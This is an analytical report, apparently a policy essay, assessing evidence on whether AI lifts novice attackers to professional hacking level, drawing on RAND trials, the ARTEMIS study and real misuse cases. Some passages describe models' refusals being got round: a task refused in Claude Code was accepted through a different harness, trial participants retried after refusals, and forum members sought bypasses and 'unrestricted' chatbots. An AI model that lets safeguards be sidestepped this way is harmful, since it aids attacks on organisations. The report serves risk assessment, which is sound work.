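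A model's score of 73% on expert tasks isn't enough to tell whether it is better or worse than an expert. The expert label describes the experience a person is supposed to need, and experienced people also fail. The model would be well ahead of veterans if they completed half of the tasks, but well behind if they completed 95%. In biology and chemistry, AISI did measure experts, and people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored only 38% and 48% on its questions.

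Different tasks are also difficult for people and for models. A person may need ten years to learn details of obscure systems that a model may have picked up in training. But the agents in the university study struggled with graphical interfaces, which most office workers can use. A model that completes an expert's task may therefore be unable to do the simpler work that comes before or after it.

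Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap between good output and better performance by people. Across the different kinds of weapon, reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's. But when the researchers compared the plans with those of people who had only public tools, they confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. A developer could therefore observe expert-level output without uplift for novices, or the reverse.

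Testing the agent alone becomes a more informative substitute for testing novices as models need less help. If a novice has little to do except start the agent, the result is a good estimate of what the novice could achieve, at least on that target. The estimate is weaker if someone has to choose the targets, set up the computers that carry out the attack, or recognise when the agent is wrong.

AISI also estimates how long its tasks would take a human expert and tracks the length of task that models can complete. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026. This measure has the same limitation, because the human times are estimates, and AISI is also running out of hard tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models later completed nearly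 all of the longest ones.

### What the two biology studies suggest about hacking

The biology studies show how misleading a convenient test could be. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult questions, mostly in written tests, and AI raised their average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI outscored experts on a virology test (27.7% to 22.2%) and on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but experts scored higher on molecular biology (32.5% to 25.3%).

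Only ten participants from outside science and engineering took the written tests behind these comparisons, and the virology test had only 60 questions, so the novices' lead on it was about three questions. Still, the gain from AI was large, and a developer that relied on such tests might conclude that novices had reached expert level.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, people spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had access to many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The researchers had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to complete the main series of tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did.

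The laboratory study still found some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The two studies' results therefore differ more on how much AI helps than on whether it helps.

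Some reasons for the gap don't apply to hacking. A chatbot can't hold a pipette or judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Hacking takes place on a computer, where an agent can do the work itself. Feedback is also faster in hacking, because a failed exploit may take seconds to correct, while a failed cell culture can set the work back by days.

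In the laboratory, people struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. That part of the job needed no manual skill, but a novice couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong. A novice could have the same trouble when an agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist. On the university network, 18% of the flaws ARTEMIS reported were not valid, and the researchers found that agents generally raised more false alarms than professionals did.

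The university study also gives some reason for optimism about computer-based tests, since ARTEMIS performed well on a real network, not just on puzzles. The warning from biology probably applies least to attacks on software that attackers can copy and test on their own computers, and most to long attacks on networks with active defenders.

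## How AI-assisted novices have performed so far

Studies of people who hacked with AI chatbots in 2024 and 2025 found little measurable improvement in their performance. By mid-2026, AI agents could solve the same kinds of challenges with almost no human help, and Anthropic had reported that engineers without security training were getting working exploits from its newest model. But no study has compared novices using AI with unassisted professionals on the same complete attacks, so nobody has directly tested whether AI lifts novices to professional level.

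### Novices with chatbots

The best evidence on novices is RAND's trial of 157 people, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half access to AI. The participants who weren't novices, whom they call "technical participants", were fairly advanced computer users, and some had a background in cybersecurity.

The AI group used chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges included three end-to-end attack chains.

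Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe the gains in completion as "generally statistically insignificant" for both groups.

If 20% of novices completed the chain without AI, a gain of 18 percentage points would raise that to 38%, while a gain of 18 per cent would raise it only to 23.6%. RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but the size of the trial limits how precise the estimate can be. If novices made up half of each group, or about 39 novices per group, and completed the chain at the hypothetical rates of 20% and 38%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 38.

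Aguirre and colleagues suggest that novices may have gained more than technical participants because of "skill-levelling", a pattern seen in other studies where AI helps the least skilled people most. Their trial is weak evidence for this, because the difference between two gains is even less certain than either gain. If technical participants went from 50% to 55%, the novices' gain would be 13 points larger than theirs, with an interval from −17 to +43.

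The failures on the harder chains are better evidence of what novices could do. They suggest that in late 2025 a novice with a chatbot and a full working day could not carry out a demanding attack. But RAND did not give the same chains to professionals, so we can't tell from these failures how far novices were from professional level. If most penetration testers would also have failed within eight hours, the gap was smaller than it looks.

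AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, without necessarily making them better at every later step. Suppose 50% of novices get past the first question without AI and 95% do with it, and 40% of those who get past it finish the chain in either group. AI would then raise the completion rate from 20% to 38%, entirely because more novices get past the first question.

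That kind of help could still matter a great deal, because it keeps people from giving up. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. But professionals can also complete the later steps, and a model that only gets people started would produce many more beginners without raising them to professional level.

Novices in the trial who completed a challenge also did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison includes only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people to finish, their times would raise the AI group's average time and make the model look less useful than it was.

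Refusals may also have held the AI group back. Half the group encountered them, and 40% of those people, about 16, had to try again three or more times. The trial therefore shows roughly what the public could do with those chatbots as sold, and may understate what the same models could have contributed with their safeguards off.

Meta had found something similar two years earlier with a weaker model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 3 405B helped 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, with hacking challenges. Each person worked for an hour without the model and then an hour with it. The model gave no statistically significant improvement in completion rates over a search engine, and the novices benefited only marginally.

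Everyone worked without the model first, so an improvement in the second hour could have come from practice. Fatigue or harder challenges could also have hidden a benefit from the model. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that success rates varied widely and that the study could detect only large effects.

This study included experts without AI and novices with AI, the two groups needed to test whether AI brings novices to expert level. But the experts worked without AI in their first hour, while the novices worked with AI in their second. Each group also had only 31 people. Even if half of each group had succeeded at a task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from novices doing 25 percentage points worse than experts to 25 points better, which is far too wide to show that novices were as good as experts.

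Neither study gives much information about models that can act autonomously. When Meta's researchers had Llama 3 405B attack a Windows machine on its own, it failed to exploit the machine effectively or keep its access. A person using it therefore had to do most of the work, as did, broadly, the people using chatbots in RAND's trial.

### The same challenges with agents

In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up that tested newer AI on the same challenges, with no new human participants. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model carry out commands on a computer, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour. Fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20, the price of 20 minutes of a penetration tester's time at $60 an hour.

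The researchers gave ordinary instructions with no meaningful knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. Installing it may still put off some non-technical people, but a chatbot can guide them. Sperisen and colleagues also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

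Between the trial and the follow-up, RAND changed the models, the program that connected them to the computer, and the people in charge of them. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from a better model and how much from letting it act. That may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to release an agent, but it means the trial's small gains can't be used to estimate how much AI helps novices now.

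Novices could probably match professionals on these particular challenges, because the agent solved all of them and took very little skill to run. If novices could run it as RAND's researchers did, they would complete at least as many challenges as any professional, probably in less time.

It is unclear whether novices could run the agent that way, because RAND did not test any novices. Its researchers had already spent months studying the challenges and knew that they had solutions. A novice might stop an agent that was making progress, believe a false report of success, or wait all night for a process that had frozen. In the biology tests by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. An agent's score is therefore only suggestive evidence of what novices could do with it.

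One of the agents also had accidental help from a different model's earlier attack on the same system. It used the progress that model had left behind, which saved time and money. Its success is weaker evidence of what an agent could do against an untouched target, but it does suggest that a company that cleans up only partly after one attack may make the next one easier.

RAND's challenges were also much easier than some of the work that skilled attackers do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Yet the same model could solve challenges that were beyond nearly all of RAND's participants. Matching a penetration tester on RAND's challenges would not make a novice equivalent to an expert exploit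 writer, or even to a penetration tester facing a wider range of targets.

Later models require even less input from their operators. In late 2026, two OpenAI models took over the hardened network Zero Energy in an AISI test that gave them only an objective. They designed experiments, built or repaired their own tools and devised new techniques, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper.

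Typing an objective takes little skill, but AISI had already done some of an attacker's work. The agents started on a machine with hacking tools and a connection to the network, and AISI told them exactly which administrator's password record to recover. A criminal would have to find a suitable company, reach its network and decide what to steal. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation.

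### An agent against ten professionals

RAND's two studies have no professional comparison group. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the December 2025 study led by Stanford researchers, includes professionals but no novices. Its ten professionals were well qualified; seven had found publicly registered flaws in software with thousands of users or more, and others worked as penetration testers.

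*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* gave every professional and agent the network access of an ordinary student. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work over four days. The researchers scored each flaw on how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit, and deducted points if a participant confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

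The best professional scored 111.4. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, came second with 95.2, ahead of a professional with 90.0. Its rank depends partly on the scoring method. ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws, while two professionals each found 13, so it would have come third on a simple count, as it would have on technical difficulty alone.

The ranking may exaggerate the differences between participants when an attacker needs only one way in. Every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave high-level control of a system, and ARTEMIS also found critical flaws. A trial that measured only whether participants could take over one machine might have shown no difference between the best professional and the worst.

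ARTEMIS seems to have worked much like a good tester. It scanned the network, picked promising machines and tried to exploit them, but it could also start a new helper agent for each lead and pursue up to eight at once. The professionals couldn't do this, and one noticed a vulnerable directory server but never returned to it. The best professionals, however, were more likely to use one flaw to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report the flaw and move on.

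When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It needed the most detailed hint to find one that exposed users' passwords. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising the flaws than exploiting them. A professional could sometimes supply such hints, but a novice wouldn't know what to suggest.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers connected the models to their tools. GPT-5 came seventh out of fifteen in one version of ARTEMIS, eleventh in OpenAI's Codex program, and last in a third system. Claude Code refused the task, but the same model did not refuse when ARTEMIS used it. A novice using a standard coding agent in 2025 would therefore have done much worse than the headline result suggests. But this obstacle is easy to remove once experts have built a good system and shared it, as the researchers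 did by publishing ARTEMIS for anyone to download.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second in the study used models from several companies and cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 an hour that the researchers calculated from American penetration testers' average pay. The $18-an-hour version used only GPT-5, found six valid flaws and came seventh.

At those prices, a professional costs 3.3 times as much per hour as the cheaper version. That is well short of the tenfold cut in Google DeepMind's former threshold, which applied to the cost of a whole attack rather than an hour of work. The gap per valid flaw is smaller, at 2.9 times. Ten hours of the cheaper version cost about $30 per valid flaw, against about $87 for the average professional at $60 an hour.

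A different wage could change the answer, however. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 for at least ten hours of work, which comes to at most $200 an hour. At that rate, a professional would cost 11 times as much per hour as the cheaper version of ARTEMIS. All these figures leave out the cost of building ARTEMIS and the pay of the researcher who watched it continuously.

The university's staff required regular security updates and ran intrusion detection on the more sensitive machines. But they knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so we can't tell from this result whether ARTEMIS or the professionals would have done better against staff who were trying to stop them.

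### Untrained people outside trials

In Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find remote code execution flaws overnight and woke up to "a complete, working exploit". Such flaws let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer.

If the account is accurate, it shows that some people without security training can obtain advanced exploits from a model. This is more than RAND's trial found, and the newer model may explain the difference. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times from the same Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had failed to exploit. But Anthropic doesn't say which programs the engineers attacked, how many engineers tried, or how many failed, so its description could fit two successes in two attempts or two in a hundred.

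In another example from the same account, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Leaving out the other runs would make the search look hundreds of times cheaper than it was.

The engineers also weren't novices in the sense that matters for the threshold, because they build software for a living and could probably tell whether the model had produced something useful. And an exploit is only one part of an attack.

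Schachner and her co-author followed one beginner for almost a year. The beginner, a computer science student and one of the two authors, used an agent system called Cybersecurity AI. After practising on easier puzzles, she tried five challenges from a national Austrian competition. They compared her results with those of 29 people who had attempted the competition's challenges and later filled in an online survey.

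The agent gave the student an overview of unfamiliar tasks and a structure for approaching them. It also let her try many strategies while spending little time on each. These observations fit RAND's finding that AI helps people get started. But the study examined how AI affects a beginner's learning, so it isn't evidence of how well beginners carry out attacks.

The paper also doesn't offer a fair comparison with professionals. Only 14% of the survey respondents called themselves experts, many used AI in their work, and they reported their times from memory. The student had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems and had taken one university security course, so she knew more than the novice in the threshold. The paper sensibly omits statistical tests, because one person can't represent a population.

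Records of real misuse are less artificial than these studies. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least-skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. This gap is surprisingly small, and Anthropic believes that AI can now carry out technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

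But a count of techniques doesn't show how well they were used or whether the attacks worked. Both groups also had AI, so the figures don't compare novices with unassisted professionals. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could study in detail, and skilled users may be better at avoiding detection and close study.

IT-Online also reports that the share of users whom Anthropic classed as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The rise may mean that AI made attackers more dangerous, that more capable criminals began using Claude, or that Anthropic became better at finding them. Most of the accounts (67.3%) used AI early in the attack chain to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to help move between machines inside a victim's network.

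### Which evidence is strongest

Of these studies, RAND's trial provides the best evidence on how AI affects novices because it is the only one that assigned them to AI at random. It gives an imprecise estimate of what 2025 chatbots added to their performance. ARTEMIS ranks second because it directly compares an agent with professionals on a real network. The agent outscored most of a small group of professionals, but the study does not show whether a novice could have used it successfully.

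RAND's follow-up ranks third. It shows that agents available to the public in April 2026 could complete challenges that almost nobody in the trial had completed. Applying this result to novices requires an extra assumption, but the assumption is reasonable for similar challenges because running the agent took so little skill. Meta's study ranks fourth. It included both novices and experts, but the model it tested is now very old, and its results don't separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice.

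The Mythos Preview account comes fifth because it can establish only that success is possible. One confirmed case is enough to disprove the claim that people without security training can never get a working exploit from AI, but no number of cases can show how often they succeed unless failures are recorded too. The study of one student comes last because it can suggest how AI helps a beginner but can't show how common that experience is.

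The best-designed trial used models that were already out of date when RAND published it, and the evidence on the newest models includes almost no novices. A developer would probably conclude from the trial alone that its models were well below expert-equivalence, but might conclude from agents' scores that they had already passed it. For simple, unpatched systems with no active defenders, the agents' results are now the better guide, because they come from much more capable AI and the operator had little to do. They are much weaker evidence about varied or well-defended networks.

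*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest on a university campus where the organisers gave participants an AI assistant and ran autonomous agents on the same new challenges. Comparing the two sets of results could help to measure what the human operator contributes. If the results differ much, testing agents alone isn't enough. To test whether AI-assisted participants matched experts, the organisers would also have needed professionals working without AI.

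The table lists the studies by rank. A "yes" for full chains means the tasks covered an attack from beginning to end, and a "yes" for defended targets means someone was actively trying to stop the attacker. None of the six studies meets all four conditions.

| Study | AI-assisted novices | Professional comparison group | Full chains | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's trial (Aguirre and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
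| ARTEMIS on a university network | No | Yes | No | No |
| RAND's follow-up (Sperisen and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Meta's study (Wan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mythos Preview account (Carlini and colleagues) | Yes, but they were engineers | No | No | No |
| Single-novice study (Schachner) | Yes, one person | No | No | No |

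## Whether lack of skill is what limits attackers

Even if a trial showed that novices with AI were as good as professionals, attacks would increase only if many people want to attack and lack nothing but skill. The case for a novice threshold assumes there are many such people, but criminologists and security economists have other explanations for why there isn't more cybercrime.

In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe the barriers of skill, trust and funding that beginners face. A beginner has to find honest sellers in communities full of scammers, pay for often expensive tools, make them work, and turn the proceeds into spendable money. Making the tools work is the only one of these tasks that clearly depends on technical skill.

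### Money, arrest and boredom

Attackers usually need other people to get paid. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) analysed nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum, from 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages of fraud, from technical tools to money laundering. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in communities for only one stage. The communities for sharing knowledge had many members in common, but those for forging identities, exploiting banks and laundering money had largely separate, specialised members.

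A novice who used AI to break into a company would probably still need some of these specialists. The hacking community had 15,025 users and the laundering community only 3,478, which fits Herley's argument that thieves run short of money mules before passwords. This is weak evidence, because launderers may be more discreet.

AI could lower the trust barrier without affecting the money problem. Someone who can ask a model to write a tool doesn't have to buy it from a stranger who may take the payment and disappear.

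It is hard to tell how many people the fear of arrest holds back, because they leave no trace. Police closed the forum RaidForums in 2022, and a successor, BreachForums, soon appeared, so the closure evidently did not deter the people already involved for long. Collier and colleagues discuss the possibility that a higher risk of arrest attracts some people, who see it as a badge of honour. AI does little to reduce the risk of arrest and may increase it, since a company that runs a chatbot can see what its users ask for.

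Boredom is a less obvious barrier. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran "booters", services that knock websites offline for a fee, and studied the forums they used. Much of the work was poorly paid customer service, server maintenance and bookkeeping, which led to burnout and the closure of services. AI agents are well suited to such work. If boredom is an important limit, AI could increase attacks by existing criminals without making anyone more skilled. A threshold based on attack volume might detect that change, but a trial of novices would not.

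Many people with the necessary skill choose legitimate work instead. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, note that well-paid technology jobs draw talent away from crime. Since mid-2025, however, members of criminal forums have increasingly complained that AI is making freelance programming work scarce. If AI pushed more programmers into crime, the number of skilled attackers would rise, and no test of a model's hacking ability could detect this effect.

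### Attackers who reuse old exploits

Mass attackers ignore nearly all the flaws they could use, which suggests that a shortage of exploits is not what holds them back. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that web attackers used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that the exploit kits criminals traded drove millions of attacks, though each kit contained no more than ten exploits and, in later years, usually three or four.

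Allodi and colleagues explain this by the fixed cost of adding an exploit. Suppose an attacker earns $1 from each computer he infects. His old exploit works on 300,000 computers, and a new one would add 20,000. The new exploit would earn him only $20,000 more, so he won't pay $100,000 to develop it. As people patch their computers against the old exploit, he loses income and the new one becomes more attractive. The full model also discounts later income.

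In the data on attacks against similar systems, about 800 days passed before half of them faced an exploit for a new flaw instead of the old one. Allodi and Massacci (2015) likewise found in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it.

This suggests that mass attackers had enough exploits to make a living, so making more people able to write them would not necessarily have led to more attacks. But if AI cut the cost in the example from $100,000 to $10,000, the attacker would add the new exploit at once and reach 20,000 more computers. Because the person who benefits is already an attacker, the example is better evidence for a threshold based on cost than for one based on what novices can do.

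Allodi and colleagues could not link attacks to individual attackers, and their analysis explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Their data are also from 2013. By 2025, the NCSC was reporting that attackers often exploited vulnerabilities within days of disclosure. Attackers may still avoid unnecessary work, but that work has probably become much easier.

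### Attacks for rent

Unskilled people can already buy much of the expertise they lack. In ransomware-as-a-service, a developer supplies the malware to "affiliates", who use it in attacks and share the ransoms with the developer. Other specialists sell access to networks they have broken into, negotiate with victims or launder the money. Booters, which are services that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, require even less skill, since the customer only has to pay and choose a website.

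Collier and colleagues write that users of such shared services need no technical skill. That is true of booters but less true of ransomware, because an affiliate who buys access to one computer usually still has to reach the rest of the network, and a tool that worked on the last victim may fail on the next.

Criminal services that rent out malware and sell access to hacked systems can reduce how much AI adds. Suppose a novice attacking small firms succeeds in 1% of attempts alone, 20% with these services, and 30% with AI. AI adds 29 percentage points over working alone but only 10 over what the novice could already buy. A trial whose control group has a search engine but no criminal services would therefore overstate AI's effect on real attackers, at least for attacks that are easy to rent.

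AI might still make crime more profitable without improving anyone's success rate. If a successful attack brings in $50,000, the novice with rented tools earns $10,000 per attempt on average. She might pay $3,000 of that to the malware's developer and $2,000 for access, leaving $5,000. If AI did both jobs for $200, she would keep $9,800. More people who could already carry out an attack might then find it worth the risk.

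The history of these services gives some support to the argument that lack of skill limits attackers. Hughes and colleagues describe cybercrime in the 1980s and early 1990s as the work of small numbers of fairly skilled people. Later, criminals packaged their tools for others to use, and then rented them out. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, says this reduced the skill barrier "to near zero" and made true volume crime possible. So a lack of skill probably did keep many people out, and cybercrime grew when they no longer needed that skill.

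Much of that growth has already happened, however. Lack of skill now mostly keeps out people who want to commit crimes that nobody has managed to package as a product, such as intrusions that the attacker must adapt to each victim. An AI agent that can adapt to an unfamiliar network could make these crimes possible for them, which rented malware never did.

### What happens on criminal forums

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs that this was happening. They took 97,895 threads containing words related to AI from underground and dark web forums. The threads were started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

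The researchers found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. People who could already program used it to save time on ordinary coding, while beginners got little from it and did better with ready-made scripts. Members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots sold as free of safeguards, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that it helped beginners learn or build working tools. The purported developers of one such product admitted it was just "an unrestricted ChatGPT".

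Beginners may have gained little partly because safeguards made the models refuse to help them, which complicates the finding about skill. From late 2024, forum members complained that methods for getting around the safeguards were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Some turned to open models, which they found slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to prevent criminals from scaling up, even though a determined person can get past them.

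The researchers also sampled later threads, up to July 2026. Forum members had begun using Claude widely for coding, much as legitimate programmers had, and were asking for and advertising AI skills. But newcomers still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful without expertise, and others finished a project but couldn't make money from it. Agents mostly did dull administrative work and ran fake social media accounts.

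Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that public forums did not show them private groups or more serious criminals, and that people with a profitable method may keep quiet. But they argue that a real breakthrough would probably have created a market in tools and guides. That was a good assumption when attackers needed special tools. It is weaker for general-purpose agents, because a beginner who can give an agent instructions in plain English has little reason to buy a guide. When forum members asked for certain kinds of bot, others told them to use the AI companies' own products, which could already do much of the job.

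Sundriyal and colleagues found more enthusiasm on Dread. Discussion of AI had spread rapidly through its communities for learning techniques, but had hardly reached those for carrying out fraud and laundering the proceeds. If discussion reflects use, AI is helping people prepare for crimes more than it helps them get paid. But people may discuss AI most while they are learning and stop mentioning it once they use it every day.

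Reported losses also suggest that AI's main effect so far has been outside hacking. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing over 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. Deceiving someone with a cloned voice requires few of a penetration tester's skills, so novices could do a lot of harm this way without approaching a professional's hacking skill.

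### Cases of misuse

In the best-known case, one criminal used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations in 2025. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that the victims included healthcare organisations, emergency services and government bodies.

Jackson and colleagues describe this criminal as having limited technical skills, but Anthropic's account is less clear. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that a single person could now do what might otherwise have taken "a team of sophisticated actors". He began by saying "If you're a sophisticated actor", so the criminal may already have been capable and no longer needed accomplices.

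The increase in volume is easier to see. In SaferAI's model of ransomware before AI, a ten-person gang makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds in about 13. This one person reached 17 organisations in a month. The comparison is rough because the gangs in the model also encrypt their victims' data and attack only firms of a certain size.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) provides the clearest example of AI raising someone's skill. It describes a criminal with "only basic coding skills" who sold ransomware that AI had written. The harm depends on what the buyers did with it. Hughes and colleagues saw only fairly trivial products advertised as coded with AI, so sellers like this criminal were apparently rare on public forums or did business elsewhere. However, one such seller could supply many customers who had never used AI themselves.

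Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also covers North Korean IT workers who used AI to scale up an existing scheme to get jobs by fraud. This is serious misuse, but a threshold that compares attack skills barely applies to it.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage, targeting about 30 organisations and breaking into a small number of them. The group was hardly made up of novices. Hughes and colleagues point out that AI mainly coordinated widely available tools so that the group could work at greater scale, and did not invent new techniques. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Frequent failures would matter less to a group that can try many targets at once, unless the failures alerted the victims.

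Amazon's case from early 2026 is the best documented. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. In several organisations, they also took over the system that manages user accounts and copied the complete password database. They targeted backup servers too, as criminals often do before using ransomware, but AWS reports no ransomware attack.

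AWS presents this as evidence that AI lowers the technical barrier, and rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. But the details show that even with AI he was far below professional level. He got into the firewalls through weak passwords, not by exploiting flaws in the firewalls themselves. He couldn't adapt when a plan didn't work, and he mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. He moved on when he met better defences, and in his own notes he described important systems at one victim as "well-protected". AI let him find and attack a very large number of badly protected organisations, but it did much less to raise his level of skill.

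| Case | Whom AI helped | What rose most | Known harm | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | One criminal | Volume | At least 17 organisations | Whether he was a novice |
| Ransomware sales, 2025 | A person with basic coding skills | Skill | Malware on sale | How much damage buyers did |
| Job fraud, 2025 | North Korean IT workers | Volume | Jobs obtained by deception | Whether it bears on hacking |
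| GTG-1002, 2025 | A state-linked group | Volume and speed | A small number of intrusions | How often AI failed |
| Firewalls, 2026 | A low- to medium-skilled attacker | Volume | Over 600 devices, several networks taken over | Whether AI raised skill much |

None of these attackers was shown to match a professional across varied targets, but each could still have done serious damage. The firewall attacker came close to being able to hold several organisations to ransom. He was still well short of professional level, so a developer using that level as its threshold would not have been obliged to act on his case.

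### Biases in the record

AI companies see only what happens on their own services. Anthropic can't observe someone who runs an open model at home, and when an attacker splits the work between two providers, as happened in Amazon's case, neither provider sees the whole attack. Skilled criminals are probably better at running open models and at splitting work between providers.

Careless attackers are also easier to catch. Amazon learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker had left his plans and his victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts attack with AI, and investigators find 30 of the novices and 3 of the experts. Novices would make up 91% of known cases but only half of the attackers.

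Estimates of how well novices do have the opposite bias. Novices who ask a chatbot for help, get nowhere and give up rarely appear in reports, so published cases can make novices look more common and more successful than they are.

Investigators usually have to infer an attacker's skill from what he leaves behind, and AI makes this harder. AWS identified AI-written tools partly by their clumsy structure and pointless comments, but an expert in a hurry might use the same code, and a novice could leave behind an elegant program he didn't understand. AWS also had stronger evidence, because the attacker's notes recorded his failures, but few investigators find evidence that useful.

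The companies that publish these cases also have products to sell. Hughes and colleagues argue that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Amazon's post, for instance, recommends several Amazon security products. Its findings may still be true, and its account of the attacker's failures is not good publicity for AI, but the incentive is a reason to trust the post's details more than its headline claim.

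### How many people lack only skill

Nobody has measured how many people would attack if they had the skill. In the hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 100,000 are willing to extort money from a company. Suppose that 30% of them could launder a ransom, 20% would accept the risk of arrest, and 10% would put up with the tedium. If these traits are unrelated, 600 people have all three. If everyone who would put up with the tedium also has the other two traits, the number is 10,000. At the worked example's $49,900 of added harm per improved novice, the total is about $30 million a year in the first case and about $500 million in the second.

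If an agent took over the dull work and half of the willing people then persisted instead of a tenth, the number would rise to 3,000 in the first case and as many as 20,000 in the second.

Forum membership gives a very rough idea of how many would-be attackers lack only skill. Dread's hacking community has 15,025 accounts. Even if each belonged to a different such person, there would be fewer than the 20,000 novices needed to add $1 billion a year in the worked example. Many of the accounts must belong to people who are just curious or who can already hack. But Dread is only one forum, and AI might attract people who would never have joined one.

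The published cases include three people of apparently limited skill who used AI to help them attack organisations or sell the means to do so. It is not clear that any of them would have stayed out of crime without AI. These cases and the forum studies suggest that, up to mid-2026, lack of skill alone kept relatively few people out of cybercrime, at least the kinds that are easy to rent as a service. There is much less evidence about intrusions that have to be adapted to each victim. The forum data also end in July 2026, before the release of the models that took over AISI's hardened network without human help.

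## Whether the threshold would trigger in time

A threshold helps only if the developer can tell that a model has reached it before the harm begins. Better models were available by the time the novice trial's results came out, and the forum studies had the same problem.

### Two clocks

Aguirre and colleagues finished their trial in January 2026, and RAND published it on 28 May. The table lists the trial's dates alongside OpenAI's cyber designations.

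| Date | Tests of novices' abilities | OpenAI's designations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | RAND's trial starts | |
| December 2025 | | OpenAI says it is treating each new model as though it could reach High |
| January 2026 | RAND's trial ends | |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, its first model at that level |
| 28 May 2026 | RAND publishes the trial | |
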